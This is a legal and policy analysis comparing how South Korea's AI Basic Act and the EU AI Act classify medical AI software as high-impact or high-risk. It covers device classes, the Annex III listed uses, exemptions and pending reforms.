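Article 2(4) makes a serious effect a separate condition, so AI used in one of the ten listed areas is not automatically high-impact. Some summaries omit this condition. Bizhankook's *World's First 'AI Framework Act' Goes Into Full Effect*, a January news article machine-translated into English, describes all AI used in the ten areas as high-impact. Under that description, appointment reminders could have the same status as an insulin pump.

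A device's MFDS class does not determine whether it is high-impact AI. Article 2(4) refers to medical devices and digital medical devices without distinguishing between classes, and the decree does not list class as a factor. A class 1 device is therefore in the listed area, and a class 4 device still has to meet the condition on seriousness.

A device's class is still useful evidence, because the criteria that MFDS uses to set it are close to the factors that MSIT considers. The maker of a class 4 device would struggle to explain why an error could not be serious, while the maker of a class 1 device could usually do so easily. Classes 2 and 3, where many prediction tools are likely to fall, need more thought.

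The two ministries could also reach different conclusions about the same device. MFDS focuses on safety and performance, while the AI Basic Act also protects basic rights. Suppose a low-class device estimates how well patients will follow their treatment, and a clinic uses the estimate to decide who may join a programme with few places. Wrong estimates might cause little physical harm, but they could repeatedly exclude people with disabilities. The company could learn very little about that problem from the device's class.

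### How a company classifies its AI under Article 33

Article 33 makes the company responsible for the first decision on whether its AI is high-impact. The company must complete this review before it offers an AI system, or a product or service that uses one. The duty applies to both AI developers and businesses that use AI, so a company that builds a triage service on a purchased model must do its own review. Lee recommends that companies buying AI secure a contractual right to the developer's conclusion and supporting documents.

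Lee suggests that a company list all its AI systems and compare each one with the ten areas. If a system falls in an area, the company then assesses how serious the system's effect is. It should keep a record even if it concludes that the system is not high-impact, because otherwise it can't prove that it did the review. The record should show which system it reviewed, which area it compared the system with and why it thought the effect was not serious.

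Skipping the review does not seem to carry its own penalty. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists the breaches for which MSIT can order a correction or impose a fine, and failing to review is not among them. But if a company skips the review and its tool turns out to be high-impact, it will probably have failed to notify users and take the required safety measures, and those breaches can lead to orders and fines.

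A company that is unsure can get free advice from a help desk that MSIT and specialist agencies run, but the help desk does not classify the AI. A company that wants a classification has to send MSIT a formal request for confirmation. These requests are optional, and MSIT opened an online service for them on the day the Act took effect. It tells companies to do their own review first and to apply only if they need further confirmation.

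The application includes a description of the product or service and an outline of the training data, among other documents. A foreign company that must have a domestic representative files through that representative, according to Shin & Kim.

Article 33 requires MSIT to answer a request and lets it set up an expert committee for advice. Such a committee could be valuable for medical software, since a technology ministry can't be expected to know clinical details such as how often doctors override a sepsis alert. The Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025 that, under the draft decree, MSIT would answer within 30 days. Lee warned in August that a reply takes considerable time, that the ministry can extend that time, and that companies should allow for this in their launch plans. A manufacturer that already needs MFDS approval would benefit from preparing both applications together.

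Most of the available figures on how companies use these services concern the help desk. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September. Of these, 212 were about the transparency rules and 249 were about everything else, including high-impact AI. Because an enquiry is not a request for confirmation, these figures do not show how many systems MSIT has classified or how many of those were medical.

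Staffing may limit how much help companies can get. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that supports MSIT, has eight people working on high-impact AI, all of whom also have other duties. 최 (2026) reports this in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*, based on documents that the lawmaker Kim Sun-min obtained for a parliamentary audit in October. Under the agency's plan, high-impact AI makes up about 30% of their work. If that share applies to each person, that equals two to three full-time staff for ten areas, from nuclear plants to school exams. The head of the NIA conceded that staffing had been inadequate and promised to consider hiring more people.

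### Complaints about vague criteria

Businesses objected to the criteria before the Act took effect. In October 2025, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, listed the scope of high-impact AI among its serious concerns about the draft decree. It also complained that the Act and the draft used the term "AI business" too broadly and inconsistently, leaving developers and the companies using their systems unsure of their duties. Edaily still reported industry concern about the criteria six months after the Act took effect, and Electronic Times described continuing confusion two months after that.

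The criticism comes from South Korea's human rights commission as well as from companies that want lighter rules. The commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably lead to gaps and loopholes, according to the Stimson Center. Because the wording is vague, a cautious company may spend money on duties that do not apply to it, while a less careful one may decide that its tool's effect is not serious and leave patients without protection.

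Interpretations of the Act differ widely on AI that companies use only internally. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business association, complained in October that the Act treats such AI like services for customers, according to the newspaper Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). At the November seminar, Kang worried instead that companies might read the Act as not covering internal AI at all.

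People also disagree about how much human involvement should affect the classification. Bizhankook describes one group that would limit high-impact AI to systems that make final decisions without a person, and another that would include any algorithm that threatens basic rights. Most medical software gives information to a clinician, so the choice between these views could determine whether a large share of it counts as high-impact.

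Kang told the seminar that businesses were considering their own "medium-risk" group for AI that may not be high-impact but could still harm consumers. This seems sensible for makers of medical software that is close to the high-impact threshold, because keeping good records and testing the software on different groups of patients is useful however the tool is classified.

The Stimson Center recommends that MSIT work with the ministries responsible for each sector to define high-impact AI by use. In medicine, that would presumably include MFDS, which already judges similar risks when it classifies devices. A shared set of medical examples would make it less likely that MFDS and MSIT give a company different answers about how dangerous a tool is.

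The government has responded by enforcing the law gently while companies get used to it. Kim Kyung-man, the head of AI policy at MSIT, told Bizhankook that 80 to 90% of the Act concerns promoting industry and that the ministry would initially focus on support. MSIT promised a grace period of at least a year. According to the Chambers newsletter, it expects to investigate and fine companies during that time only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. This is a reasonable response to companies that fear a fine for an honest mistake, but it leaves unclear how to classify a tool, and the duties still apply during the grace period.

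### Changes under way

MSIT has also begun to revise the criteria. In September, Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported that the government was rewriting its guidelines on confirming high-impact AI and on the duties that follow. The government aims to publish the new version in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, and to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport.

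At the end of March, MSIT set up a separate study group of about 50 people to discuss possible changes to the Act itself. It has subgroups for academics and legal specialists, industry, and civil society. Each subgroup discusses changes, and the full group then tries to reconcile their views. A drafting group began turning the results into legal text in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026). It includes the subgroup heads because written minutes had not fully conveyed what people meant in the discussions.

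The drafters are also considering AI agents, robots and bills from the National Assembly. Where the subgroups strongly disagree, the NIA is considering offering two or more versions of an article instead of forcing a compromise. MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026, after consulting other government bodies. Any change to Article 2(4) would need a vote in the Assembly, but MSIT can revise its guideline without one.

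One of the bills, proposed on 3 August, would let the state designate and manage "high-risk AI models" that threaten national security or public safety, 안 reports. The name could cause confusion, because this category would have little to do with high-risk AI in the EU. A hospital's prediction tool could be high-risk in the EU and high-impact in Korea without falling into the Korean bill's high-risk category.

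The timing of the guideline is the more immediate problem for makers of medical tools. The minimum grace period ends in January 2027, the same month the government hopes to publish the new version. If MSIT misses that target and does not extend the grace period, companies could face ordinary enforcement for up to five months under criteria the ministry is already replacing.

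## The EU route through medical device law: Article 6(1)

In the EU, a medical tool's device class largely determines whether it is high-risk AI, whereas in Korea the class is only evidence of how serious an error could be. If a notified body has to check an AI medical device before it goes on sale, the device is normally a high-risk AI system under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act. The manufacturer does not have to separately assess how much harm the AI could do, because device law already classifies products by risk.

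### The two conditions

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is a product regulated by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
- That product needs a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into service.

The MDR and IVDR are in Section A of Annex I. For products covered by the laws in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. For products covered by the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly, and the EU adds AI requirements to the product laws instead.

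The software must also be an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. A calculator that adds up points from a published risk chart, using fixed rules that people wrote, probably is not an AI system. It may still be a medical device, but Article 6(1) would not apply.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat AI as the product itself if the provider markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and an Annex I law regulates it directly. A lung cancer tool that hospitals buy separately from their X-ray machines fits this description, even if the company supplies it as an update, an add-on or a remote service. Products sold to consumers are not exempt, so a diabetes app can fall under Article 6(1) even if no clinician uses it.

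The provider classifies its own system. The European Commission suggests that providers in doubt ask the AI Act Service Desk or a market surveillance authority. This is less formal than asking MSIT for confirmation in Korea. But a notified body will often have already checked the device's class in the EU, and the rest of the analysis is usually short.

### The table in MDCG 2025-6

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, which also represents the member states, endorsed joint answers to common questions about medical devices and the AI Act. These answers, published as MDCG (2025) and usually cited as MDCG 2025-6, include a table that applies Article 6(1) to each device class. The version below splits some rows and adds examples in which the software is assumed to use AI.

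| Type of device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No | App that predicts ovulation to help users conceive |
| MDR class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes | Rarely prediction software |
| MDR class IIa | Yes | Yes | Software that ranks chemotherapy options |
| MDR class IIb | Yes | Yes | Software that scores depression from symptoms |
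| MDR class III | Yes | Yes | Software that diagnoses acute stroke from scans |
| MDR Annex XVI, products with no medical purpose | Yes, except some class I products | Yes, with the same exception | Laser equipment for hair removal |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No | Software that operates a simple laboratory analyser |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes | Rarely prediction software |
| IVDR class B | Yes | Yes | Software that reads a home pregnancy test |
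| IVDR class C | Yes | Yes | Software that estimates the risk of Down syndrome |
| IVDR class D | Yes | Yes | Software that interprets tests confirming HIV infection |
| Device that a hospital makes and uses itself | No | No | A hospital's own sepsis model |

The table is not binding, and the document describes it as non-exhaustive. The document predates the Digital Omnibus, so its 2027 dates are out of date, but the two conditions have not changed and the table is still a good guide.

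Almost all diagnostic software meets both conditions. Stand-alone software with a medical purpose is itself a device, which satisfies the first condition. Nearly all of it is in MDR class IIa or higher, or in IVDR class B or higher, which satisfies the second.

The second row matters little for prediction tools, because software cannot be sterile or a surgical instrument. But software could have a measuring function, and the device would then be high-risk under the table.

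### Which devices escape

The devices that fall outside Article 6(1) are mainly ordinary class I devices, non-sterile class A laboratory devices, and devices that hospitals make for their own use under the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR. Software that isn't a medical device also falls outside it, unless another law in Annex I covers that software. Any of these products may still be subject to high-risk duties, because Annex III separately lists uses that can make AI high-risk.

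Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that a manufacturer cannot use self-certification to keep class I software out of the high-risk category. This conflicts with the MDCG table, which seems right.

The disagreement stems from a rule in some EU laws on products such as toys and machinery, which lets a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognised). In the draft guidelines, the Commission treats this conditional self-assessment as equivalent to a third-party check. A toy maker therefore can't change its product's AI Act status by choosing the cheaper procedure.

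Manufacturers of ordinary class I medical devices, by contrast, may assess their own devices whether or not they use harmonised standards, as Osborne Clarke itself points out. Device law never requires a third-party check of these devices, or a substitute for one as a condition of self-assessment, so they do not meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

### Why high-risk status does not raise the device class

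Device class determines AI Act status, but MDCG states that high-risk status under Article 6(1) does not move a device into a higher class under the MDR or IVDR. For example, a class IIa tool that becomes a high-risk AI system remains in class IIa.

The label "high-risk" can therefore mislead when applied to medical tools. Software that analyses arterial stiffness to help prevent illness can be in class IIa, and software that diagnoses acute stroke is in class III. If they use AI, both are high-risk AI systems, although a wrong result from the stroke software is far more likely to kill someone quickly.

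Two tools with the same AI Act status can receive quite different levels of scrutiny, because the device class still affects how closely a notified body examines each product. For classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies often review the technical documentation for a representative sample of a manufacturer's devices instead of every device. MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules apply to high-risk AI.

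For Article 6(1), the important boundaries are between classes I and IIa under the MDR and between classes A and B under the IVDR. The boundary between classes IIa and IIb matters less. A manufacturer and a notified body might disagree about whether a tool drives treatment or only informs it, which could decide between those two classes. The outcome affects the device assessment, but the tool is a high-risk AI system in either case.

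Those boundaries give companies a reason to word their claims carefully. If the maker of a class I ovulation app that uses AI starts to advertise it for contraception, the app moves to class IIb and becomes a high-risk AI system.

A few AI Act rules apply regardless of device class. MDCG gives the prohibited practices and transparency duties as examples. A class I app with a chatbot may have to tell users that they are talking to AI, even though the app is not high-risk.

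### What the Digital Omnibus changed for safety components

AI is often one part of a larger device, such as a scanner, pump or surgical robot. It may not count as a separate product, and Article 6(1) then applies only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI used in robot-assisted surgery as an example of such a component.

Under the original definition, a safety component was one that fulfilled a safety function, or whose failure endangered people or property. The European Union concluded that this was too unclear and could make more AI high-risk than the Act's approach justified. The Digital Omnibus on AI made four changes:

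- A component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.
- AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- Despite that exclusion, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- A third-party assessment no longer counts if the product needs it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

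The third change limits the second considerably. Even if a manufacturer describes a feature as a convenience, it still has to consider what would happen if the feature failed. The examples below apply the new rules to AI inside larger devices that need a notified body.

| AI feature | Purpose | Possible result of failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a surgical robot's arm near a major blood vessel | Prevent injury | Severe bleeding | Yes |
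| Silences alarms that a patient monitor judges to be false | Reduce noise for staff | Staff miss a cardiac arrest | Yes |
| Sets the radiation dose of a scanner | Improve image quality | Excessive radiation | Yes |
| Remembers a radiographer's preferred screen layout | Convenience | A few seconds' delay | Probably not |

The Commission's draft guidelines define failure broadly, including false negatives, false positives, delays and performance that drifts over time. A medical prediction model can therefore fail by giving a wrong answer even when the software runs exactly as its developers designed it. The risk has to be more than theoretical, and financial loss or inconvenience alone is not enough.

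The new exclusion makes little difference to software that is itself the device, because it concerns only safety components, and Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product in separate wording. The maker of a chest X-ray tool could accurately describe it as assistance for radiologists, but it would still be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, whether or not it is also a safety component.

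The fourth change affects the second condition, so it could in theory help a product that is itself a device. In practice, notified bodies check medical devices mainly to protect patients and users. Even the limited checks on a class I measuring device relate to health, since a wrong measurement can lead to wrong treatment.

### The power to limit duplicate duties

The Digital Omnibus also added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission reduce overlap between the AI Act and the product laws in Section A, including the MDR and IVDR. The Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where a product law gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, but only if this does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

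The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the rules on risk management, training data, human oversight and quality management. The Commission must specify which AI systems benefit, which duties it is limiting and on what conditions. It must do this through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers given by a law. The deadline is 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk duties start to apply to devices. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

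If the Commission uses the whole year and Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, manufacturers might not learn which duties they can drop until about six months before those duties apply. Many will have had to design their compliance systems by then.

Device makers already need quality management and risk management systems, so there is a reasonable case for the Commission to limit duties that overlap with them. The case is weaker for AI-specific rules because, as MDCG notes, the MDR and IVDR do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems. For example, clinical evidence can show that a model is accurate overall without revealing that its training data contained too few older patients.

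Limiting duties under Article 2(13) would not change the classification. A sepsis alert in class IIb would still be a high-risk AI system, but its manufacturer might have fewer separate AI Act requirements to meet.

### The Commission's draft classification guidelines

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, two months before the Digital Omnibus became law. The draft quotes the old definition of a safety component, although its explanation of a safety function is already close to the new definition. The Commission will need to take account of the amended text in the final version.

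The draft gives device makers a general method and few medical examples. Its Article 6(1) chapter lists medical devices among the regulated products but illustrates the rules with lifts, gas appliances, toys and thermostats. The Commission may issue more detailed guidance for individual sectors, but for now MDCG 2025-6 is more useful for most medical software.

In the general chapter, the European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them. It adds that a system marketed for a very broad range of purposes may count as intended for high-risk uses unless the company consistently excludes them.

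Suppose a company sells a general chatbot, demonstrates how it diagnoses rashes from photographs, and writes "not for medical use" in its terms. The demonstration would be strong evidence of a medical purpose under both the MDR and the AI Act. The outcome is less clear if the company never mentions health and users start asking about their symptoms. Article 6(1) requires the chatbot to be a medical device, or part of one, so broad marketing alone should not meet that requirement.

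Like the MDCG documents, the guidelines are not binding. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

### The proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR

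On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed revising both device regulations (COM(2025) 1023). In *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, Trevino says the main changes are looser classification rules for certain devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, faster routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines for notified bodies. Trevino complains that most commentary has ignored the changes to the IVDR, which would have the same legal force as those to the MDR.

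Two parts of the proposal matter for Article 6(1). The first would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of Annex I. The second would change the classification rules for software, which could put some tools in a lower class. Osborne Clarke notes that this could change which products need a notified body. The table compares the possible effects on a tool now in class IIa.

| Outcome for the tool | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? | Do the high-risk duties apply directly? |
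|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in class IIa, with the MDR in Section A | Yes | Yes | Yes, from August 2028 |
| Stays in class IIa, with the MDR in Section B | Yes | Yes | No, apart from a few AI Act provisions |
| Moves to class I | No | No | No, unless Annex III applies |

Under the second outcome, the tool would keep its high-risk label, but most of the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply to it directly. Any equivalent requirements would have to come from device law. The power to adopt delegated acts under Article 2(13) would also lose most of its purpose for medical devices, because it concerns overlap with laws in Section A.

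The third outcome, a lower class, would be a larger change because it would remove both the notified body's check and the Article 6(1) classification. Lawmakers who intended only to simplify the assessment of low-risk software could also end up exempting it from the AI Act's requirements on training data and human oversight.

The main argument for the reform is that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. Device makers already produce clinical evidence, manage risks and submit most software to a notified body. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus states that companies subject to both sets of rules can face unnecessary duplication in testing, documentation and reporting, and that this particularly affects smaller firms. *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports similar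 calls for a simpler framework at a conference in Barcelona.

The case for moving devices to Section B is weaker than the case for reducing duplication. The AI Act already lets manufacturers combine their documentation and quality systems, and Article 2(13) allows the Commission to remove duties that overlap. Moving the MDR and IVDR would also affect duties that have no close equivalent in device law. Supporters would need to show that the revised device rules will cover the risks those duties address.

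In *Medizinprodukte*, the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband welcomes some progress in the reform but warns that the member states' position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Several of its members work as notified bodies and earn fees from assessments, so they have a commercial interest. The warning still deserves attention for software, since a doctor using a prediction tool usually can't tell from its output whether the model was poorly tested.

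The EU has already had a version of this argument. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, disagreements about Annex I delayed a deal on the Omnibus that negotiators had expected in late April 2026. Lawmakers eventually moved only machinery to Section B and, to avoid a gap in protection, required the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer part of the critics' objection.

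The proposal is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position by 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* says the committee's text keeps most of the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote in December.

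A manufacturer planning a product for 2028 therefore has to prepare for the present rules while lawmakers consider replacing them. The safest preparation is work it would need under either set of rules, such as gathering representative test data and good clinical evidence. It has less reason to build a separate compliance system for the AI Act before it knows whether the MDR and IVDR will stay in Section A.

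## The EU route through listed uses: Annex III and its exemption

Under Article 6(2) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, even if the system is outside device law or in too low a device class for Article 6(1). Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems, but few that score individual patients are likely to qualify.

### How the list works

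Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Software in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose is one of the listed uses. The list is closed, and the Commission can change it only through delegated acts. Korea's list can more easily cover uses it doesn't name, because its item on individual rights gives hiring and loans only as examples.

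The EU test also lacks Korea's condition that the effect be serious. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, there is no separate assessment of how much harm a listed system could do. The provider can only argue that one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) applies.

Most of the health-related uses are in point 5, on essential services. One of its four entries covers credit scoring, which rarely involves medical software. The table gives examples from the Commission's draft for the other three.

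| Entry in point 5 | High-risk | Outside the entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Public benefits and services | Dividing limited home-care hours among eligible people | Identifying people who need preventive care, if the result does not affect their access to it |
| (c) Life and health insurance | Estimating an applicant's chance of death to decide on life cover | Checking whether a claim is valid under the policy |
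| (d) Emergencies | Ranking patients in an emergency department | Estimating healing times to plan the use of beds |

### Public benefits and health care services

Entry (a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare services". It also covers AI used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

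Suppose a regional health authority uses AI to invite women for mammograms. If the AI also checks whether each woman is eligible, the European Commission considers it high-risk. If it only identifies women who need preventive care, it falls outside the Annex III entry, provided that nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude people. That condition may be hard to meet if the software identifies 10,000 women and the clinics have 3,000 appointments, because the authority will be tempted to start with the highest scores.

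The Act does not define "public authority". The Commission looks to case law from the EU's Court of Justice, under which the term covers bodies that the state has set up under public law and private bodies with special powers to provide services of public interest. Some public hospitals may fit this description. Even so, a doctor's choice of treatment does not look much like an eligibility decision, which usually means granting or refusing something based on predefined criteria. AI that selects patients for a public rehabilitation programme with few places is much closer to one. A patient turned away by a private clinic may lose just as much, but the entry does not cover a clinic that rations its own places on its own behalf.

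Systems under entry (a) also get less relief from the transitional rules than insurers' models do, because AI intended for public authorities faces a 2030 deadline. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes this deadline.

### Life and health insurance

Entry (c) covers AI for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. The European Commission treats either one as enough, although the word "and" could suggest that a model has to do both. The Commission's reading is sensible because a model that leads an insurer to refuse an applicant may never produce a price.

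Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or withdraw cover, or to set its terms. A model therefore counts even if the insurer accepts every applicant and uses the model only to exclude back problems from some policies. Pricing can include predicting a group's annual medical costs to set its members' premiums. The Commission also includes private long-term care insurance, some personal pensions, and policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies, but it excludes car and home insurance. EU law is therefore much clearer than Korean law about insurers' models.

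The Commission leaves claims handling out of entry (c), even though it accepts that claims handling can affect what people get from their insurance. This exclusion is hard to justify by harm alone, because a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation could be far worse off than one whose premium is slightly too high. The exclusion does follow the wording of the entry, since checking a claim against a policy is different from assessing someone's future risk. The public sector faces a stricter rule. In the Commission's examples, AI that flags suspicious applications for public sickness benefits is high-risk under entry (a), because a flag can delay or stop the benefit.

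Osborne Clarke suggests that entry (c) could also cover clinical risk tools whose scores reach an insurer's underwriters, if the insurer's use is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not excluded it in its documentation, advertising and terms of service. The firm acknowledges that the draft does not directly address this situation. Its reading probably goes too far for a tool sold only to hospitals, because the Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose that the provider defines. A provider can easily avoid the argument by ruling out underwriting in its instructions and not advertising to insurers. An insurer that still uses the tool for underwriting may take on the provider's duties.

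### Emergency calls, dispatch and triage

Entry (d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or decides which call they answer first, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The wording is awkward, and the European Commission at one point describes the last group as AI for dispatching triage systems, which makes little sense. The Commission's examples are clearer and include AI that ranks patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that judges how urgently people who contact a mental health crisis service need help.

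For emergency calls, the classification depends largely on whether the software evaluates what the caller is saying. Software that detects signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call is high-risk, while software that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is outside the entry. The two products could look very similar on screen, where the only visible difference might be a red warning beside the words "not breathing" in the transcript.

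The entry covers only emergencies, so scheduling ordinary appointments is outside it. A tool that ranks people waiting for a routine skin examination should be outside it too, although entry (a) could apply if a public authority uses the ranking to decide who gets the service.

Both triage examples assume that the software performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. Ranking emergency patients usefully seems to require some clinical assessment, but nurses might do that part, with the software only sorting patients by the urgency codes the nurses have entered. A tool that works out urgency from symptoms and vital signs, however, has a medical purpose and is probably a medical device, so much real triage software may also fall under Article 6(1).

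### Ordinary diagnosis is not on the list

Annex III does not list diagnosing disease or predicting a patient's risk to guide treatment. The EU mostly leaves those uses to Article 6(1), so a diagnostic tool that falls outside Article 6(1) will often not be high-risk.

Tools that use signals from the body may fall under point 1(b) of Annex III, which covers AI that categorizes people by sensitive attributes, such as health, inferred from biometric data. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft gives the example of a system that records how patients walk and sorts them into early and advanced stages of disease. The firm advises developers of tools for monitoring Parkinson's disease or detecting dementia to check this entry.

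The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than EU data protection law does, because it doesn't require that the data can identify anyone. The European Commission's draft guidelines include heartbeats and electrical recordings of the heart and brain. If the final guidelines keep this approach, point 1(b) could cover much heart and brain software, including tools that hospitals build for themselves. That seems too broad, since a patient who asks a doctor for a diagnosis is in a very different position from someone whom a company secretly sorts by health or ethnicity. For now, developers of such tools can't assume that they fall outside Annex III just because it doesn't list diagnosis.

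Point 1(c) covers emotion recognition, and the Commission treats such systems as high-risk even when their purpose is medical. Mental health software that infers a patient's emotions from their voice or face could therefore also be high-risk.

### The four conditions for an exemption

A provider can exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III if the system meets one of four conditions. The European Commission interprets all four narrowly because an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), such as class IIa devices.

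One condition is that the AI performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates. For example, a health insurer could use AI to sort an application's attachments into laboratory reports, doctors' letters and identity documents. If the AI also marked some of the letters as "useful" or ranked the applicants, it would be evaluating the information and would not meet the condition.

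AI can also qualify for the exemption if it improves the result of work that a person has finished. Suppose an official has granted someone ten hours of home care a week and explained why in a letter. AI could make the letter clearer, or flag that twelve hours appears in another paragraph. It could not propose six hours instead, because this would replace the official's decision. The Commission notes that lawmakers deliberately chose "improve" rather than "review".

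The condition on detecting patterns or deviations gives AI a larger role. A health authority could use AI to compare completed home-care decisions with earlier ones and find that one office refuses care unusually often. The software would have to explain the discrepancy, and someone would have to review the case properly before changing the decision. If the AI derived its own criteria from the old decisions and proposed a new result, it would not meet the condition.

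Finally, the AI may perform a preparatory task, such as searching, indexing or translating material before a person assesses a case. The Commission accepts a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age, but not one that gives legal advice on the applicant's eligibility. AI can also show rescuers each casualty's location and body temperature, but ranking the casualties by urgency would be triage rather than preparation.

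The Commission also exempts AI that summarises medical reports for decisions on health care benefits, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. This is the most doubtful of its examples, because a patient could lose several hours of home care if the summary leaves out two recent falls and a busy case handler never opens the original reports. The provider should at least link each statement in the summary to its source and test how often the software omits important facts.

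Splitting a system into parts does not avoid the rules. If a document sorter feeds a model that sets premiums, and their joint outputs influence the decision, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system. Osborne Clarke concludes that a single module with a listed use makes the entire system high-risk, but the Commission's draft excludes parts that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to that use. A hospital platform's appointment calendar could therefore fall outside the high-risk category even if its triage module does not.

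### Why profiling rules out most risk scores

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health.

A patient risk score nearly always fits this definition, because software calculates it automatically from a person's data to predict that person's health. If a model gives an insurance applicant a 12% chance of serious disease within five years, the insurer might call the score preparatory because an underwriter reads it before making a decision. That argument would fail under the profiling rule. It would also fail without that rule, because the European Commission does not regard a specific evaluation of a case as preparatory.

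Profiling removes the exemption only from systems that have a listed use, so it does not make a tool high-risk by itself. A hospital's readmission score profiles patients, but if staff use it only to plan follow-up calls, the hospital does not need an exemption because Annex III does not list that use.

Not all processing of patient data is profiling. Grouping patients by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment about them. The same applies to displaying a thermometer reading. But software that uses the reading to estimate a patient's chance of infection profiles the patient, because it evaluates their health.

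The rule also protects people other than patients. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system checks recruitment decisions for unusual patterns but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it cannot use the exemption. By the same reasoning, a health authority's audit tool would lose its exemption if it started to score individual officials.

### What a provider must document and register

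The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. If it does, the system escapes the high-risk duties, but the provider must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe:

- the system's intended purpose
- why the system has a use listed in Annex III
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why
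- why it does not perform profiling

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus on AI kept this duty, but providers no longer have to include a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the member states where it is available. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes this as a relaxation of the registration rules, but stresses that providers must still document their assessments and that national authorities can ask to see them.

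The change saves providers little work, because they still have to write down their reasons. It makes the database less useful to hospitals and patients, who can see which condition a provider relies on but not why. The Commission encourages organisations buying AI to check the database, but a hospital that wants to know the reasons will now have to ask the provider, and would do well to make their disclosure a condition of purchase.

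National authorities can check the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. A provider that relies on the exemption should therefore keep its assessment up to date. For example, adding a risk score to a document search tool could end the exemption.

### When a tool meets both routes

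Suppose a triage tool uses symptoms and vital signs to recommend which emergency patients a doctor should see first. If the tool is a device in class IIa or higher, it meets Article 6(1), and its use is also listed in entry (d) of Annex III. It is high-risk either way, but the provider still needs to know whether one or both routes apply, because the routes have different start dates and some duties apply only to Annex III systems.

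The European Commission's draft is unclear on whether a triage device can be high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. It states that triage devices meeting Article 6(1) are "also" high-risk under that article, which suggests that both routes can apply, but it then applies Annex III to systems for which Article 6(1) "is not applicable", as if the two were exclusive. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both at the same time.

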